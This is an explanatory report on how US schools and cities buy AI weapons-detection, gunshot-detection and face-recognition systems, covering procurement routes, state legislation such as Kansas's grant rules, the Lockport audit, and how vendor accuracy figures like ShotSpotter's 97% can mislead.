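# Evidence Standards in Public Purchasing of AI Security Systems for Schools and Cities

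## Which AI security systems do schools and cities buy?

AI security systems use trained software to analyze sensor readings and raise an alert when the result resembles a threat. School districts buy them to find guns and knives at entrances, spot drawn guns on camera, or catch written threats before anyone acts on them. Cities buy them to locate gunfire and watch public places. The Las Vegas area's transit agency, for instance, runs gun-detection software at all of its transit centers. The technology gained visibility after the 2018 shooting that killed 17 people in Parkland, Florida, according to *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, an overview in the nonprofit science magazine Undark.

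Few people bring a weapon to a given school on a given day, and armed attacks are far rarer. A district can therefore run a system for years without learning whether it would work when needed. When it buys a system, it has to rely on evidence from others, often the vendor.

### What each product senses and misses

An entrance scanner is a pair of upright panels that people walk between. An ordinary metal detector reacts only to metal, so keys and pocket change set it off. The scanner sends out low-frequency electromagnetic fields, and its software estimates an object's material, size and shape. Evolv Express, made by a Massachusetts company, works this way. When it alerts, a tablet beside the lane shows staff a red box around the place to search, according to Evolv's *Building Safer Experiences for Millions Worldwide*.

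This method relies on detecting metal. Evolv describes its system as designed for "metallic weapons, especially firearms", and knives are harder to detect. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025), an interim report to the state legislature, notes that detection of smaller knives in particular depends on how the buyer sets the device. In 2022, according to police, a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife in his backpack through Evolv scanners and later attacked a classmate with it. Weapons can also come in through doors without scanners. In 2025, a student shot and wounded four people at a Dallas high school with metal detectors after a classmate let him in through a locked side door, according to Blad's *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (2026).

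Many harmless objects set off the scanners. Blad lists spiral-bound notebooks, instrument cases and water bottles, and in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, officials tell students to hold their Chromebook laptops above their heads as they walk through. Evolv acknowledged in a 2023 post that certain Chromebooks can cause alerts because parts of them resemble part of a weapon. In the same post, the company said that its public marketing is "intentionally not specific" to avoid helping attackers, and that it explains the limits to customers' security staff. That argument has some merit, since an attacker could use a published list of blind spots, but parents and school board members who see only the public material can't tell what the scanner misses.

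Camera gun detection software labels the objects in each frame of video (a dog, a person, a possible gun), often using cameras that a school already owns. The main suppliers are Omnilert, ZeroEyes and VOLT AI, whose product also flags fights and medical emergencies. A gun in a bag or under a jacket doesn't appear in the video, so the software can react only after someone has drawn the gun and a camera has a view of it.

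Omnilert's system ran into that limit at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, when a 17-year-old fired ten shots in the cafeteria within 17 seconds, killing one student and wounding another before he killed himself. The system was active but raised no alert. The company told Undark that there were cameras at the location, but that the gun never came into view of those "running visual gun detection". It has since advised schools to switch the software on for every eligible camera where they can. That can cost districts more, because vendors commonly charge by the camera and districts commonly license only some of theirs.

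Gunshot detection systems are designed for outdoor or indoor use. ShotSpotter, which SoundThinking sells mainly to cities, uses microphones spread across a neighborhood. When several of them pick up the same bang, software compares the arrival times to calculate where it came from, and classifies it as gunfire or something else, such as fireworks. The Maryland Center for School Safety describes an indoor ceiling sensor that detects both the sound of a shot and, using infrared, the muzzle flash. Both types detect a gun only after it has been fired, and buyers hope they will lead to a faster response.

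Software that scans students' messages and online activity analyzes text rather than a physical signal. It covers school accounts or school-owned devices and flags language or behavior that suggests violence or self-harm. Lightspeed Systems, a vendor, applies AI to students' browsing on school devices. Igbonoba's *AI in School Security* (2025) reports that a Lightspeed executive said the product weighs the context of a student's activity because simple keyword matching would produce many false positives. Software of this kind cannot detect a threat that a student speaks aloud or types on a private phone outside the school's accounts.

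Unlike the other systems, face recognition identifies who a person is, not what the person carries. The software measures a face in a camera image, compares it with a list of stored photographs (of people a school has banned, for example) and sends an alert when the match is close enough. It cannot find a weapon or flag an attacker who is not on the list, and a student at the school usually would not be on it. Experts have criticized these tools for errors, especially with people of color and gender-nonconforming people. Companies that sell camera gun detection distance themselves from face recognition, and ZeroEyes states that its platform does not perform it.

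### How an alert travels from sensor to police

Suppose a boy outside a gym holds up something dark and angular in front of a camera that runs gun detection software. The software scores how closely the object fits its category for guns. If the score crosses a set threshold, the system sends out the image. Otherwise nothing happens, and nobody learns how close the score came.

A person then reviews what the software flags. ZeroEyes sends the image to its own operations center, where the screens stay blank until the software flags something. At VOLT AI, a trained reviewer watches a few seconds of video from before and after the flagged moment, then decides whether to alert the school or the authorities. Omnilert lets a district use either the company's reviewers or the district's own staff. In Maryland, the school system's security office typically checks the alerts, and several people receive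 each one in case one of them misses it.

The alert then goes to people who can act on it, such as an administrator who looks at the image, a guard who walks over, or a dispatcher who sends a patrol car. ZeroEyes sends confirmed alerts to local police automatically, and the whole sequence reportedly takes less than five seconds. Any of these handovers can go wrong. One did at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County in October 2025, when police handcuffed a student over a bag of chips that Omnilert's software had flagged as a gun. Eberhart covered the resulting lawsuit in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held liable* (2026).

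When an entrance scanner raises an alert, a staff member takes the student aside, searches the bag or passes a handheld wand over the student, and finds the weapon or the water bottle before the student goes in. Someone reviewing a camera alert has only a picture, and police may already be driving to the scene before anyone gets close enough to examine the object. False alarms from scanners therefore mostly waste time and embarrass students, while a false alarm from a camera can bring armed officers to a child.

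Vendors and buyers call the threshold the sensitivity setting. Raising the sensitivity makes the system alert on weaker resemblances, so it catches more threats but also stops more harmless people. Kenneth Trump, a school safety consultant in Ohio, told Blad that schools can cut false alarms by turning the detectors down, but then risk missing the guns and knives they bought the detectors to find. Two schools with the same model can therefore get quite different results, and a performance figure means little unless the buyer knows which setting produced it.

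Three measures describe those results. The detection rate is the share of real threats that a system flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless people, objects or sounds that it flags. The confirmed share, or positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that turn out to be real threats. Because each measure divides by a different total, a system can do well on one and poorly on another. The confirmed share also depends on how common real threats are. Where they are very rare, most alerts can be false even when the false alarm rate is low.

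A busy school guard will know the confirmed share at least roughly from experience. The detection rate is much harder to learn on the job, because a gun that passes through unnoticed is never logged.

### What the systems cost and how many schools have them

Maryland has unusually complete data. The Maryland Center for School Safety surveyed and met with all 24 of the state's school systems in 2025 and published the results that December. The school systems reported the prices themselves.

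| Device | Systems using it | Systems considering it | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld metal detector | 14 | 2 | about $210 each (one system's figure) |
| Walk-through detector | 6 | 6 | about $17,500 per device |
| Walk-through detector with AI | 3 | 0 | about $100,000 per device |
| Video analytics with AI | 4 | 6 | about $3,000 per school, plus $100 to $300 per camera per year |
| Indoor gunshot detector | 1 | 1 | about $1,100 per sensor |

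Fifteen of the 24 used only handheld wands. The $17,500 device does more than a plain metal detector because it applies an algorithm that may distinguish a phone or a metal water bottle from a weapon. The additional $82,500 buys a camera view, AI classification and the red box on the screen. The survey cannot show whether it also buys a higher detection rate, because the center names no products or vendors and gives no error rates.

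Schools keep paying for these systems after they buy them. One school system reported paying $10,000 to $25,000 a year in license and maintenance costs for a single system with AI. Two reported frequent repairs, and one of those keeps its scanners running with parts salvaged from broken units. But the school systems described staffing as the largest operating expense and the main barrier to adoption. A lane needs at least two people, and an entrance should ideally have three or four, since most entrances need two or more lanes during the morning rush. One school system put the average cost of a full-time employee at $82,000, so three new hires for one entrance would cost $246,000 a year, more than the two AI scanners they would operate. Most districts cannot afford such hires, so they pull teachers, administrators and security staff from other work and give them between an hour and a day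 of training, usually from the vendor.

Camera software looks cheap by comparison, but the Maryland prices come from only two school systems, and others pay more. Igbonoba reported $385 per camera stream per year for VOLT AI's software in the Robinson school district in Texas, and $500 for Omnilert's, with discounts for larger orders. A school with 100 cameras would pay $10,000 a year at the lowest Maryland price and $50,000 at Omnilert's undiscounted rate, and human review can cost extra.

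School systems' interest in AI weapons screening can change quickly. In the autumn of 2025, none of the 24 school systems was considering a walk-through detector with AI, but by August 2026 the superintendent in Montgomery County, Maryland, had signed a contract to pilot AI weapons screening in high schools, as Ramirez reported in *MCPS leaders face questions over AI weapons screening contract* (2026). In March 2026, lawmakers in Georgia, South Carolina and Rhode Island were considering bills to require weapons detection at the entrances of all public schools.

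Nobody has a reliable national count of schools that use AI detection. Federal data show that 6.2% of high schools did daily metal detector checks in the 2021–22 school year, but no federal agency tracks AI detection. The nearest substitute is a spring 2026 survey by the research center of Education Week, a trade newspaper. *See Which Safety Technologies Schools Are Betting On* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports that 25% of respondents said their schools or districts used AI camera monitoring for threats or fights, and 21% said they used screening that identifies weapons without metal detectors. Only 116 district leaders and 41 principals answered that question. Even if they were a perfectly random sample, the 25% figure would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The camera monitoring category is also broader than gun detection.

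Vendors' own counts fill some of the gap. Evolv says its systems are in more than 1,900 school buildings and screen about a million people in education each day. That would be roughly a fifth of the nearly five million people a day that Evolv reported screening across all venues, including stadiums and hospitals, in mid-2026. Omnilert told Undark that more than 600 schools in 50 districts use its gun detection. These counts are evidence that the products sell, but they don't measure whether the products work.

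### What it would mean for a system to work

A buyer who asks for proof that a system works may want to know whether it detects weapons. That depends on the sensor, the software and the sensitivity setting, and a tester can measure it by carrying real weapons and ordinary school objects past the machine and counting the alerts. Sales material tends to offer other evidence. Evolv, for example, reports more than 5,000 firearms "tagged" across schools in the first half of 2026, among more than 173 million screenings. If the count is right, the scanners do find guns, but it doesn't give a detection rate because nobody knows how many guns went through unflagged.

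A buyer may instead want to know whether the whole alert process works, from camera placement to the officer's arrival. A test of the software alone cannot establish this. At Antioch, the gun was not in the camera's picture, so even a perfect classifier would have missed it. In April 2024 a student walked through the metal detectors at the Dallas school and later shot a classmate, and school police blamed human error. Only a test that includes the staff, doors and radios would expose a weakness like that. Juan Gilbert, a computer scientist at the University of Florida, told Undark that he did not know what schools do when an AI system raises a false alarm, whereas everyone knows the routine at a metal detector.

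Parents mostly care whether anyone is safer. Evidence that a device detects well and staff respond well doesn't show this, because students who want to hurt each other might do it off campus or without a weapon. Seven Maryland school systems told the Maryland Center for School Safety that safety had improved, and some spoke of a "huge deterrent effect". But they were judging their own purchases, and the center does not report a comparison with similar schools that had bought nothing. The center says no definitive research shows that these systems reduce incidents. It adds that Maryland's school systems often put more basic needs ahead of weapons detection, such as doors that lock and radios that work throughout the building.

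## How are the purchases made, and when is evidence asked for?

U.S. school districts and cities usually have to seek competing offers for purchases above a certain price. State law and local policy set that price and the exceptions, mainly to prevent favoritism and overpaying. These rules require officials to compare vendors, but not to test a product or have anyone else test it.

### Five routes to a contract

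In competitive bidding, the buyer publishes a request for proposals listing what it wants, vendors respond, and a committee scores the responses. The buyer can demand proof in the request, when it has not committed to anything and every vendor wants to win. Whether it does depends on who writes the requirements.

Iowa invited bids in November 2025 for camera software that its schools could use for up to ten years. The state's request, Iowa Department of Management's *Autonomous Gun and Incident Detection & Alerting Software* (2025), requires an alert within one or two seconds of the software detecting a drawn gun and covers encryption in detail, but its scope of work sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false alarm rate. Vendors must document their success with, for example, "case studies, metrics or third-party validation", so a vendor's own case study would be enough. The state also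 wants "deep-learning AI" that is not "ML-based", which no product can supply, because deep learning is a kind of machine learning (ML). However, Iowa law requires performance measures in state contracts, and the state asked vendors to propose incentives and penalties. A school district's request listed on BidNet Direct, a website for public tenders, calls for entrance scanners that can screen at least 1,500 people an hour with "minimal false positives", but it sets no numerical limit on those false positives. Testing comes after the district has picked the vendor.

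A sole-source purchase is made without competing bids. Officials typically have to explain why only one supplier will do, and they could ask for test results at that point, but they can show that a product is unique without showing that it is accurate. For purchases below the price threshold, they may not have to explain much.

With a cooperative contract, one public body runs a competition and others buy from the winner on the same terms. For example, ESC Region 13, a Texas education service center, lists ZeroEyes as a vendor under a contract for "Safety Equipment, Supplies & Services" (*ZeroEyes, Inc*). The body that runs the competition is best placed to demand proof, but a competition for such a broad category is unlikely to include a gun detection test. A district that joins later can still ask for evidence, though it no longer has rival bids to use as leverage. Starbridge, a firm that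 advises companies on selling to public bodies, tells them to lead with cooperative contracts at one New York district "to bypass the low $20,000 bid threshold". That advice doesn't show how often districts go along with the tactic. Iowa's contract will also be open to local governments and other states, so any weakness in its requirements could affect their purchases too.

A free pilot is the buyer's best chance to collect its own evidence. Staff can carry test weapons past the device and log false alarms for weeks before the district pays anything. But because the district isn't buying anything, purchasing rules generally don't apply, and nobody has to set a standard the device must meet. The vendor also gets its equipment into the building before its rivals do.

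When a state grant pays for the equipment, the state becomes another decision-maker. It could require evidence once on behalf of hundreds of districts that can't test the equipment themselves, or it could provide the money without requiring any. New York voters approved a $2 billion school technology bond in 2014, and EdScoop's *Facial surveillance, other school security upgrades raise eyebrows in New York* found that 25 of the first 53 districts to win approval had set aside money for high-tech security. In a later round, such projects received $51.5 million of $111 million, according to the New York Civil Liberties Union's *Statement on New High-Tech School Security Projects*.

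### Kansas: from a one-vendor clause to a tender

In February 2024, Kieran Carroll, the chief strategy officer of ZeroEyes, gave a live demonstration to the Kansas House committee that handles school budgets. The hearing was "informational", so rival vendors had no chance to pitch. Carroll said that monitoring 25 cameras in each of the state's 1,300 school buildings would cost $8.5 million a year, or about $260 per camera. Carpenter reported in *Districts contracting with Pennsylvania company qualify for state matching funds* that ZeroEyes had hired four lobbyists in Kansas and others in more than a dozen states.

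An early draft of the school budget bill named ZeroEyes outright. Legislators then took out the name and put in a description. The governor's veto message, Kansas Register's *Message from the Governor Regarding House Substitute for Senate Bill 387* (2024), reproduces the clause, which set nine conditions for any gun detection software that schools bought with state grants. The software had to:

- work with existing security cameras;
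- hold a designation under the SAFETY Act, the federal law that limits a vendor's liability after a terrorist attack;
- meet information security standards;
- come with a constantly monitored operations center;
- be developed in the United States without third-party or open-source data;
- have a patent that includes a training database of real firearm video;
- be in use in at least 30 states;
- collect no biometric or personal data; and
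- detect three broad classes of firearm, with at least 300 subclasses and 2,000 permutations.

No condition concerned how often the software finds a gun or mistakes something else for one. The requirement for 300 subclasses did not test this either, since software can have labels for 300 kinds of gun and still miss most of the guns that appear on camera. Omnilert, with customers in hundreds of schools, failed at least three conditions because it had no patent, no SAFETY Act designation and no presence in 30 states. Kristey Williams, the Republican who chaired the committee, argued that student safety could not wait for a standard bidding process and that no alternative existed.

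Governor Laura Kelly, a Democrat, struck out the clause in May 2024 but kept the $5 million for school safety grants. She wrote that the conditions would turn the grants into "a no-bid contract" and stop schools from spending the money on radios, security staff or building repairs. The year before, 188 districts had requested $14 million from the $5 million fund. Kelly did not raise the missing evidence of accuracy.

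In 2025 the legislature approved $10 million for gun detection alone. Kelly let this version stand because it included competitive bidding, according to KCUR's *Kansas wants to use AI to spot guns in schools* (2025). Pat Pettey, a Democratic senator, complained that legislators had dropped the general security grants at the same time, which left schools no state money for other security measures. ZeroEyes, Gades Sales of Wichita, and CIS Data Services of Springfield, Missouri, bid that October, according to The Lawrence Times's *Kansas looking at three bidders for $10 million contract* (2025). The tender repeated four of the nine vetoed conditions, according to the summary on BidNet Direct: compatibility with existing cameras, the SAFETY Act designation, the monitored operations center, and development in the United States without outside data. The summary does not list the patent or 30-state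 conditions.

This time the state did set performance thresholds, which is a real advance on the 2024 clause. The Sentinel's *AI gun detection software coming to Kansas schools* (2025) reports that the tender required a true positive rate of at least 90% for visible, unholstered guns and no more than 5% false positives, with 60 seconds to validate a detection and 60 seconds to deliver the alert. But the 5% limit is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. If it refers to alerts, at least 95 in every 100 must be real guns, which would be very demanding where guns are rare. If it refers to images, it is far too lax, since ZeroEyes advertises that it can analyze more than 36,000 images a second, and the limit would allow 1,800 false flags a second at that rate.

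It is also unclear how bidders had to prove that they met the thresholds. ZeroEyes told KCUR earlier that year that its false alert rate isn't a number "that we put out there". The company may have given the state a figure in confidence, so the lack of a public one doesn't mean it missed the thresholds, but parents and school boards have no way to check whether it met them.

Kansas chose ZeroEyes as the vendor, HPPR reported in *Kobach opens up funding for AI gun detection software* (2026). The law had called for installation by the end of December 2025 and full operation by the end of February 2026, but Attorney General Kris Kobach did not announce until January that schools could apply. Schools have reason to move quickly. According to the Kansas Attorney General's *Kansas Safe and Secure Firearm Detection Grant Program*, his office pays out the money first come, first served, up to $500,000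 per district, and a school that misses its invoice deadline loses its grant. Because the state has already picked the vendor, a district decides only whether to apply. The question of evidence will come up again when the state money runs out and the district must pay for the software itself.

### Other states and the vendor's defense

Kansas was one of many states where ZeroEyes sought this kind of law. In *Just 1 company appears to meet requirements in several states*, Lieb and Hanna (2024) found that ZeroEyes also appeared to be the only company that qualified under laws enacted in Michigan and Utah in 2023, bills passed in Florida and Iowa in 2024, and proposals in Colorado, Louisiana and Wisconsin. Missouri's legislature approved $2.5 million in matching grants for software with the anti-terrorism designation, but Governor Mike Parson vetoed the money in June 2024 (ABC News, *Missouri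 governor vetoes school safety initiative to fund gun-detection surveillance systems*).

Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, told Lieb and Hanna that the company does not pay legislators to write it into bills. He said legislators who do so are "doing their homework" and making sure they get "a vetted technology". This defense has some merit, because legislators without technical staff need some way to screen out untested products. A federal designation and a long customer list are at least hard to fake. But they are poor substitutes for an error rate, and the count of 30 states measures sales. If states admit only vendors that many states already use, they exclude newer products with better test results.

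Omnilert's marketing chief, Mark Franken, said his company would "love to bid", which he had a commercial interest in saying. Jason Stoddard, who directs school security in Charles County, Maryland, had no apparent commercial interest, and he called the 30-state requirement "probably the most egregious thing that I have ever read" in legislation. Stoddard described the technology as "absolutely wonderful" but objected that 95% of schools probably have more urgent needs.

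Some legislators responded by giving rivals time to catch up. Iowa's legislators postponed the designation requirement until July 2025, and when the state opened its tender that November, at least one competitor, IntelliSee, submitted a proposal. Utah held a competition and in December 2023 signed a statewide contract worth up to $3 million with Aegix Global, a Salt Lake City company. The contract (Utah State Board of Education, 2023) gave the board 30 days after delivery to inspect the software and treated it as accepted unless the board rejected it, so the software could be accepted without being tested.

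### Lockport: evidence that came after the purchase

The school district in Lockport, New York, bought face recognition and gun detection through nearly every route described above. Soon after the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, the district's insurance broker introduced it to Tony Olivo, whose firm offered free security assessments of every school building. Lockport then received $4.27 million from the state technology bond and assigned $3.8 million of it to security. In July 2015, Olivo's firm and SN Technologies, a Canadian software company, tried out SN's product at Lockport High School with various guns, in consultation with local police. The district's timeline, *Smart Schools Project*, records this trial but gives no results.

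Olivo did not ask other vendors for information until June 2016, nearly a year after the trial, by which time he was the district's paid technology consultant. He gave them four days to respond. He told the district that the other vendors would need time to develop such software or would charge more than it could afford, but state auditors later found no written proof of his claim. In June 2017 the district licensed SN's product, AEGIS, without seeking bids. It sent the $95,750 purchase order to Olivo's own firm, which SN's website listed as a partner at the time. Two months later the district asked for proposals to supply the hardware and allowed one day for responses. Only SN responded. The school board then passed a resolution requiring every bidder for equipment at its other schools to use AEGIS. The auditors called the resolution "inaccurate and misleading" because it said that the district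 had chosen the software competitively.

The state comptroller published the audit in 2022. News outlets drew opposite headlines from it, but both can be right because they concern different purchases. Governing's *Lockport Schools Facial Recognition Bid Was Legal* stressed that New York law did not require bids for a software license. Biometric Update's *NY State audit finds bidding for school facial recognition system was improper* emphasized other purchases, for which officials had not shown that they followed state bidding law or the district's own policies. The district replied that the auditors had found no financial irregularity, and that it made sense to extend a system its staff already knew and liked. Because of the audit, Starbridge now advises sellers to avoid larger sole-source deals in Lockport and use cooperative contracts instead.

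The dispute over accuracy came two years after the license. In August 2019 SN's chief executive, KC Flynn, told officials that the face recognition algorithm had ranked 49th of 139 in tests of racial bias by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Patrick Grother, who ran those tests, told Vice that NIST had never tested an algorithm matching Flynn's description, and that he had warned the district's lawyer. An accounting firm, Freed Maxick, then reviewed the claims. SN had said that the algorithm misidentified Black men twice as often as white men, and Black women ten times as often. According to the accountants, NIST's results for the algorithm SN claimed to use were four times as often for Black men and sixteen times as often for Black women. The gun detector also mistook broom handles for guns, according to emails from early 2020.

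Flynn denied misleading anyone. He said AEGIS was more than 99.9% accurate for every race and gender, and cited the Freed Maxick report as proof. SN paid for that report, though Flynn said SN had no part in the review. A system can be more than 99.9% accurate overall and still make most of its few errors on one group, so his figure does not refute the accountants' finding about bias.

The district switched the system on in January 2020 anyway, with state approval. The state education department had held up the launch over student privacy, and its conditions included keeping students out of the database. The legislature required an independent study, which the purchase process had not. In December 2020 the governor signed a moratorium on biometric technology in schools until the state had examined it. According to News 12, the resulting report acknowledged that the risks of face recognition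 in schools "may outweigh the benefits" and cited potentially higher false positive rates for people of color. In September 2023 the education commissioner banned face recognition in the state's schools and lifted the moratorium for other biometric tools. By then the district had received more than $3.1 million in bond money for the project.

### Mandates, fear and small staffs

A law that requires every school to screen for weapons goes further than a grant, because schools can no longer choose to buy nothing. Of the three such bills before state legislatures in March 2026, only Georgia's had passed a chamber. Blad mentions no minimum detection rate or other performance standard in any of them. Georgia schools could comply with handheld wands or ordinary metal detectors, although legislators mostly discussed AI systems. They suggested that districts pay from existing state safety grants,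 but an official in Cobb County, which has 109 schools, said that many districts had already committed that money to school police.

The Georgia bill's sponsor, Chuck Efstration, represents the area around Apalachee High School, where a shooter killed four people in 2024. Students from the school told legislators in tears that the new detectors made them feel safe. Efstration argued that courthouses screen visitors even though someone might leave a door open, and that schools deserve the same. He is right that an imperfect safeguard can be worth having, but it has to catch enough weapons to justify its cost, and the courthouse comparison doesn't show how many a given scanner catches.

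Fear pushes officials to act quickly, and testing takes time. Williams made that argument in Kansas when she defended skipping the bids. Kenneth Trump, the school safety consultant, told KCUR that districts also buy high-tech systems to show parents they are doing something. A visible device does that immediately, regardless of its detection rate.

Most districts employ no one who could design a detection test or question a vendor's statistics, so they rely on outsiders. Lockport, for example, relied on a consultant with ties to the product. Baltimore's city schools, a large district, agreed to a four-year, $5.46 million deal with Evolv in 2024 while the FTC was still investigating the company's marketing, according to Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing*. The settlement that followed let some schools cancel their contracts, but only if they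 had signed between April 2022 and June 2023.

Because attacks are rare, a poor choice is hard to notice after the purchase. Brian Graham, the superintendent in Grand Island, New York, began looking for a system after a gunman killed ten people in 2022 at a Buffalo grocery store where his staff shopped. His district has used ZeroEyes for three years and just signed for three more. "First off, it works," he told KCUR. No attacker had come to his schools in that time, but the software had spotted toy guns, which the company's reviewers recognized as fakes, and real guns carried by school police officers. Those detections are encouraging but, like Evolv's count of tagged firearms, they don't give a detection rate.

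## What does a vendor's accuracy figure tell a buyer?

Vendors often sum up a detector's performance in one percentage and call it accuracy. In statistics, accuracy is the share of a system's decisions that are correct, counting both alarms and non-alarms. Almost everyone who walks into a school is unarmed, so the few decisions that involve a gun barely affect the percentage.

### One school year in four cells

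If 1,500 students walk through a school's entrance scanner once a day for 180 days, that makes 270,000 entries a year. We assume that one entry in 50,000 involves a gun, or 5.4 a year. No school knows its true rate, but this one is plausible, since Evolv says its scanners tagged 5,000 firearms in 173 million school screenings, or about one in 35,000. We also assume that the scanner flags 90% of the guns and 5% of the harmless entries.

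| | Gun | No gun | All entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 4.9 | 13,500 | 13,505 |
| No alarm | 0.5 | 256,495 | 256,495 |
| All entries | 5.4 | 269,995 | 270,000 |

The detection rate comes from the first column (4.9 of 5.4 guns) and the false alarm rate from the second (13,500 of 269,995 harmless entries). The confirmed share comes from the top row, where about five of 13,505 alarms are real, or roughly one in 2,800.

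Accuracy is the sum of the two correct cells, 4.9 and 256,495, divided by all entries, which gives 95%. An unplugged scanner would miss every gun, but it would also raise no false alarms on the 269,995 harmless entries, so its accuracy would be 99.998%. That is higher than the 99.9% that SN Technologies claimed for its face recognition in Lockport.

The confirmed share follows from three numbers:

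confirmed share = (D × p) ÷ [D × p + F × (1 − p)]

Here D is the detection rate, F is the false alarm rate, and p is the share of entries that involve a gun. The numerator is the share of entries in which the system detects a real gun, and the denominator adds the share that trigger false alarms. For the school above, the result is 0.000018 ÷ (0.000018 + 0.049999), or 0.036%.

A vendor can supply D and F if someone has measured them, but p depends on the building. At a venue where one visitor in 100 carried a gun, about one in every six or seven of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. The share of alarms confirmed at one kind of site therefore doesn't apply to another.

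At a school, the share of alarms that are real depends mainly on the false alarm rate. Perfect detection would raise that share only from one in 2,800 to one in 2,500, while a false alarm rate of 50% would lower it to roughly one in 28,000. For even half of the alarms to be real, the scanner could wrongly stop only about one in 55,000 harmless entries.

### When a low confirmed share is acceptable

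The scanner may still be useful even if it finds only one gun for every 2,800 alarms. It stops about 75 students a day. If guards picked 75 students at random, they would expect to find one gun in nearly four years. With the scanner they would find almost five a year, provided that each search turned up the gun. At a 50% false alarm rate the advantage shrinks, because guards would search half the school every day, and a random search of that size would find half the guns.

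Whether 75 false alarms a day are tolerable depends on the response to each one. If each alarm leads to a ten-second bag check, the checks take about 13 minutes of staff time a day, and the average student gets stopped nine times a year. Many schools would accept that, although the check is useful only if the guard still does it properly on the 2,800th alarm. At a 50% false alarm rate, the checks take more than two hours of staff time a day. If each alarm brought armed police, one false alarm a week might be too many. A camera system that can summon police therefore needs a far lower false alarm rate than an entrance scanner, or reviewers who reliably catch false alarms before police are called.

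The confirmed share also doesn't measure how many guns got through. Suppose a second scanner flags only 45% of guns but halves the false alarm rate to 2.5%. Its confirmed share is also one in 2,800, even though it misses more than half the guns. A vendor could truthfully advertise that more than 99.99% of the people either scanner cleared had no gun, but this would also be true of the unplugged scanner.

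### ShotSpotter's 97%

SoundThinking has long advertised its gunshot detection system as 97% accurate. On a web page answering critics, the company, then called ShotSpotter, said that this figure covered all customers over two years, "including a 0.5% false positive rate", and that an outside firm had confirmed it. The company calculates the figure itself, and the outside firm, Edgeworth, recalculated it from the company's records in audits the company commissioned. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) reports 97.69% for 2019 to 2021, and Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) reports 97.63% for 2022, a year with 270,367 alerts.

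The error count starts with the police. If officers decide that an alert was wrong, or learn of gunfire that produced no alert, their department can report it to the company. Staff there open a ticket, review the incident and decide whether the system made an error. Four outcomes count:

- an alert when there was no gunfire;
- gunfire that the system detected but did not publish as an alert;
- gunfire that the system never detected; and
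- an alert that put the gunfire more than 25 meters from where it happened.

The company does not count an error if it finds that the police report was mistaken, or if the gunfire was of a kind the system isn't meant to detect, such as shots fired indoors, outside the coverage area or from a small-caliber weapon. Both audits define small caliber as less than 25 millimeters, which would exclude shots from every ordinary handgun. This is presumably a mistake for .25 caliber, which is about six millimeters.

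The company counts an alert as correct in its accuracy figure unless someone disputes it. If officers drive to an empty street, find no shell casings or witnesses, and leave without reporting an error, the alert counts as correct whether the noise was a pistol or a firecracker.

Edgeworth found that ShotSpotter's customers reported 0.36% of alerts in 2022 as false, or about 970 alerts. ShotSpotter calls this a false positive rate, but it appears to be a share of alerts. A false positive rate would be a share of all the harmless bangs that the microphones picked up. The 0.36% figure also depends heavily on how often police report false alerts. If departments reported one in ten, the true share would be 3.6%, and if they reported one in a hundred, it would be 36%. The audits don't show which is closer to the truth.

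Missed gunfire is even harder to count. Both audits open with a Brookings Institution estimate that 88% of gunshot incidents go unreported to police. If that is right, police would never hear about most of the shots ShotSpotter misses, so they couldn't report them as errors. The 97% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of gunfire that ShotSpotter detects.

Edgeworth recognized that the result depended on client departments reporting errors, so it checked whether those that reported few had inflated it. When it excluded the 10% that reported the fewest potential errors, accuracy for 2019 fell from 97.39% to 96.65%, and the drops for 2020 and 2021 were also below one percentage point. This is good evidence that a few departments with low reporting don't explain the high figure. But the check only compares departments with one another, so if even the diligent ones report few of their false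 alerts, the figure will be too high for all of them and the check won't detect it.

In 2021 the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group critical of ShotSpotter, found that 89% of the system's alerts in Chicago turned up no gun-related crime and 86% led to no report of any crime, according to a brief from the University of Michigan (2026). The 89% is far from the company's 0.36% because the two counts treat alerts in opposite ways when police find nothing. The company assumes gunfire unless a client objects, while the center counts only the crimes that police recorded. Someone who fires into the air and walks off may leave no evidence, so the 89% is not the share of false alerts either. The true share could lie almost anywhere between the two figures.

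Edgeworth's list of errors includes false positives if a client reports them, so an earlier memo from the University of Michigan (2022) goes too far in stating that the 97% figure ignores them. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a Stanford law journal article, raises the more basic objection that the company has largely skipped the validation testing and error analysis that a forensic method needs. In its *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), a reply to a police reform group, SoundThinking answers "Not true" to the charges that it never published validation results and that the Edgeworth audit is unreliable.

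A validation test would settle more than either side's count, since testers who fire real guns and set off fireworks at recorded times know what made each noise and don't have to infer it from what police found later. Accuracy matters because every alert can send officers out expecting gunfire. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* cites critics who fear that false alerts lead to over-policing in minority neighborhoods.

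### Omnilert's alerts in Baltimore County

Omnilert's software searches video from about 9,500 school cameras in Baltimore County, Maryland, under a three-year, $2.6 million contract, according to The Baltimore Banner. The state's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after police handcuffed students at Kenwood High School in October 2025. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the office found that Omnilert's monitoring system kept 96% of the objects the software flagged from reaching the schools. Fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded between November 2023 and November 2025 required police notification.

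Four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials in November 2026. According to Matthews, their complaint cites the same investigation as evidence that more than 99% of alerts were false positives.

If both percentages apply to the same period, then out of 10,000 flagged objects, the monitoring system dismisses 9,600 and forwards 400, and fewer than four of those require a call to the police. The 96% dismissal rate shows how much sorting the software leaves to the next stage. It is weak evidence of how well that stage does the sorting, since a reviewer who dismissed everything would score 100%.

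The complaint's 99% figure seems to come from counting every forwarded alert that did not require police as a mistake. Matthews cautions against this, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A real gun carried by a school police officer wouldn't require a call either. The complaint is probably right, though, that very few of the alerts that reached the schools showed a real threat. Based on the arithmetic, we should expect a low confirmed share like this from almost any gun detector in a school.

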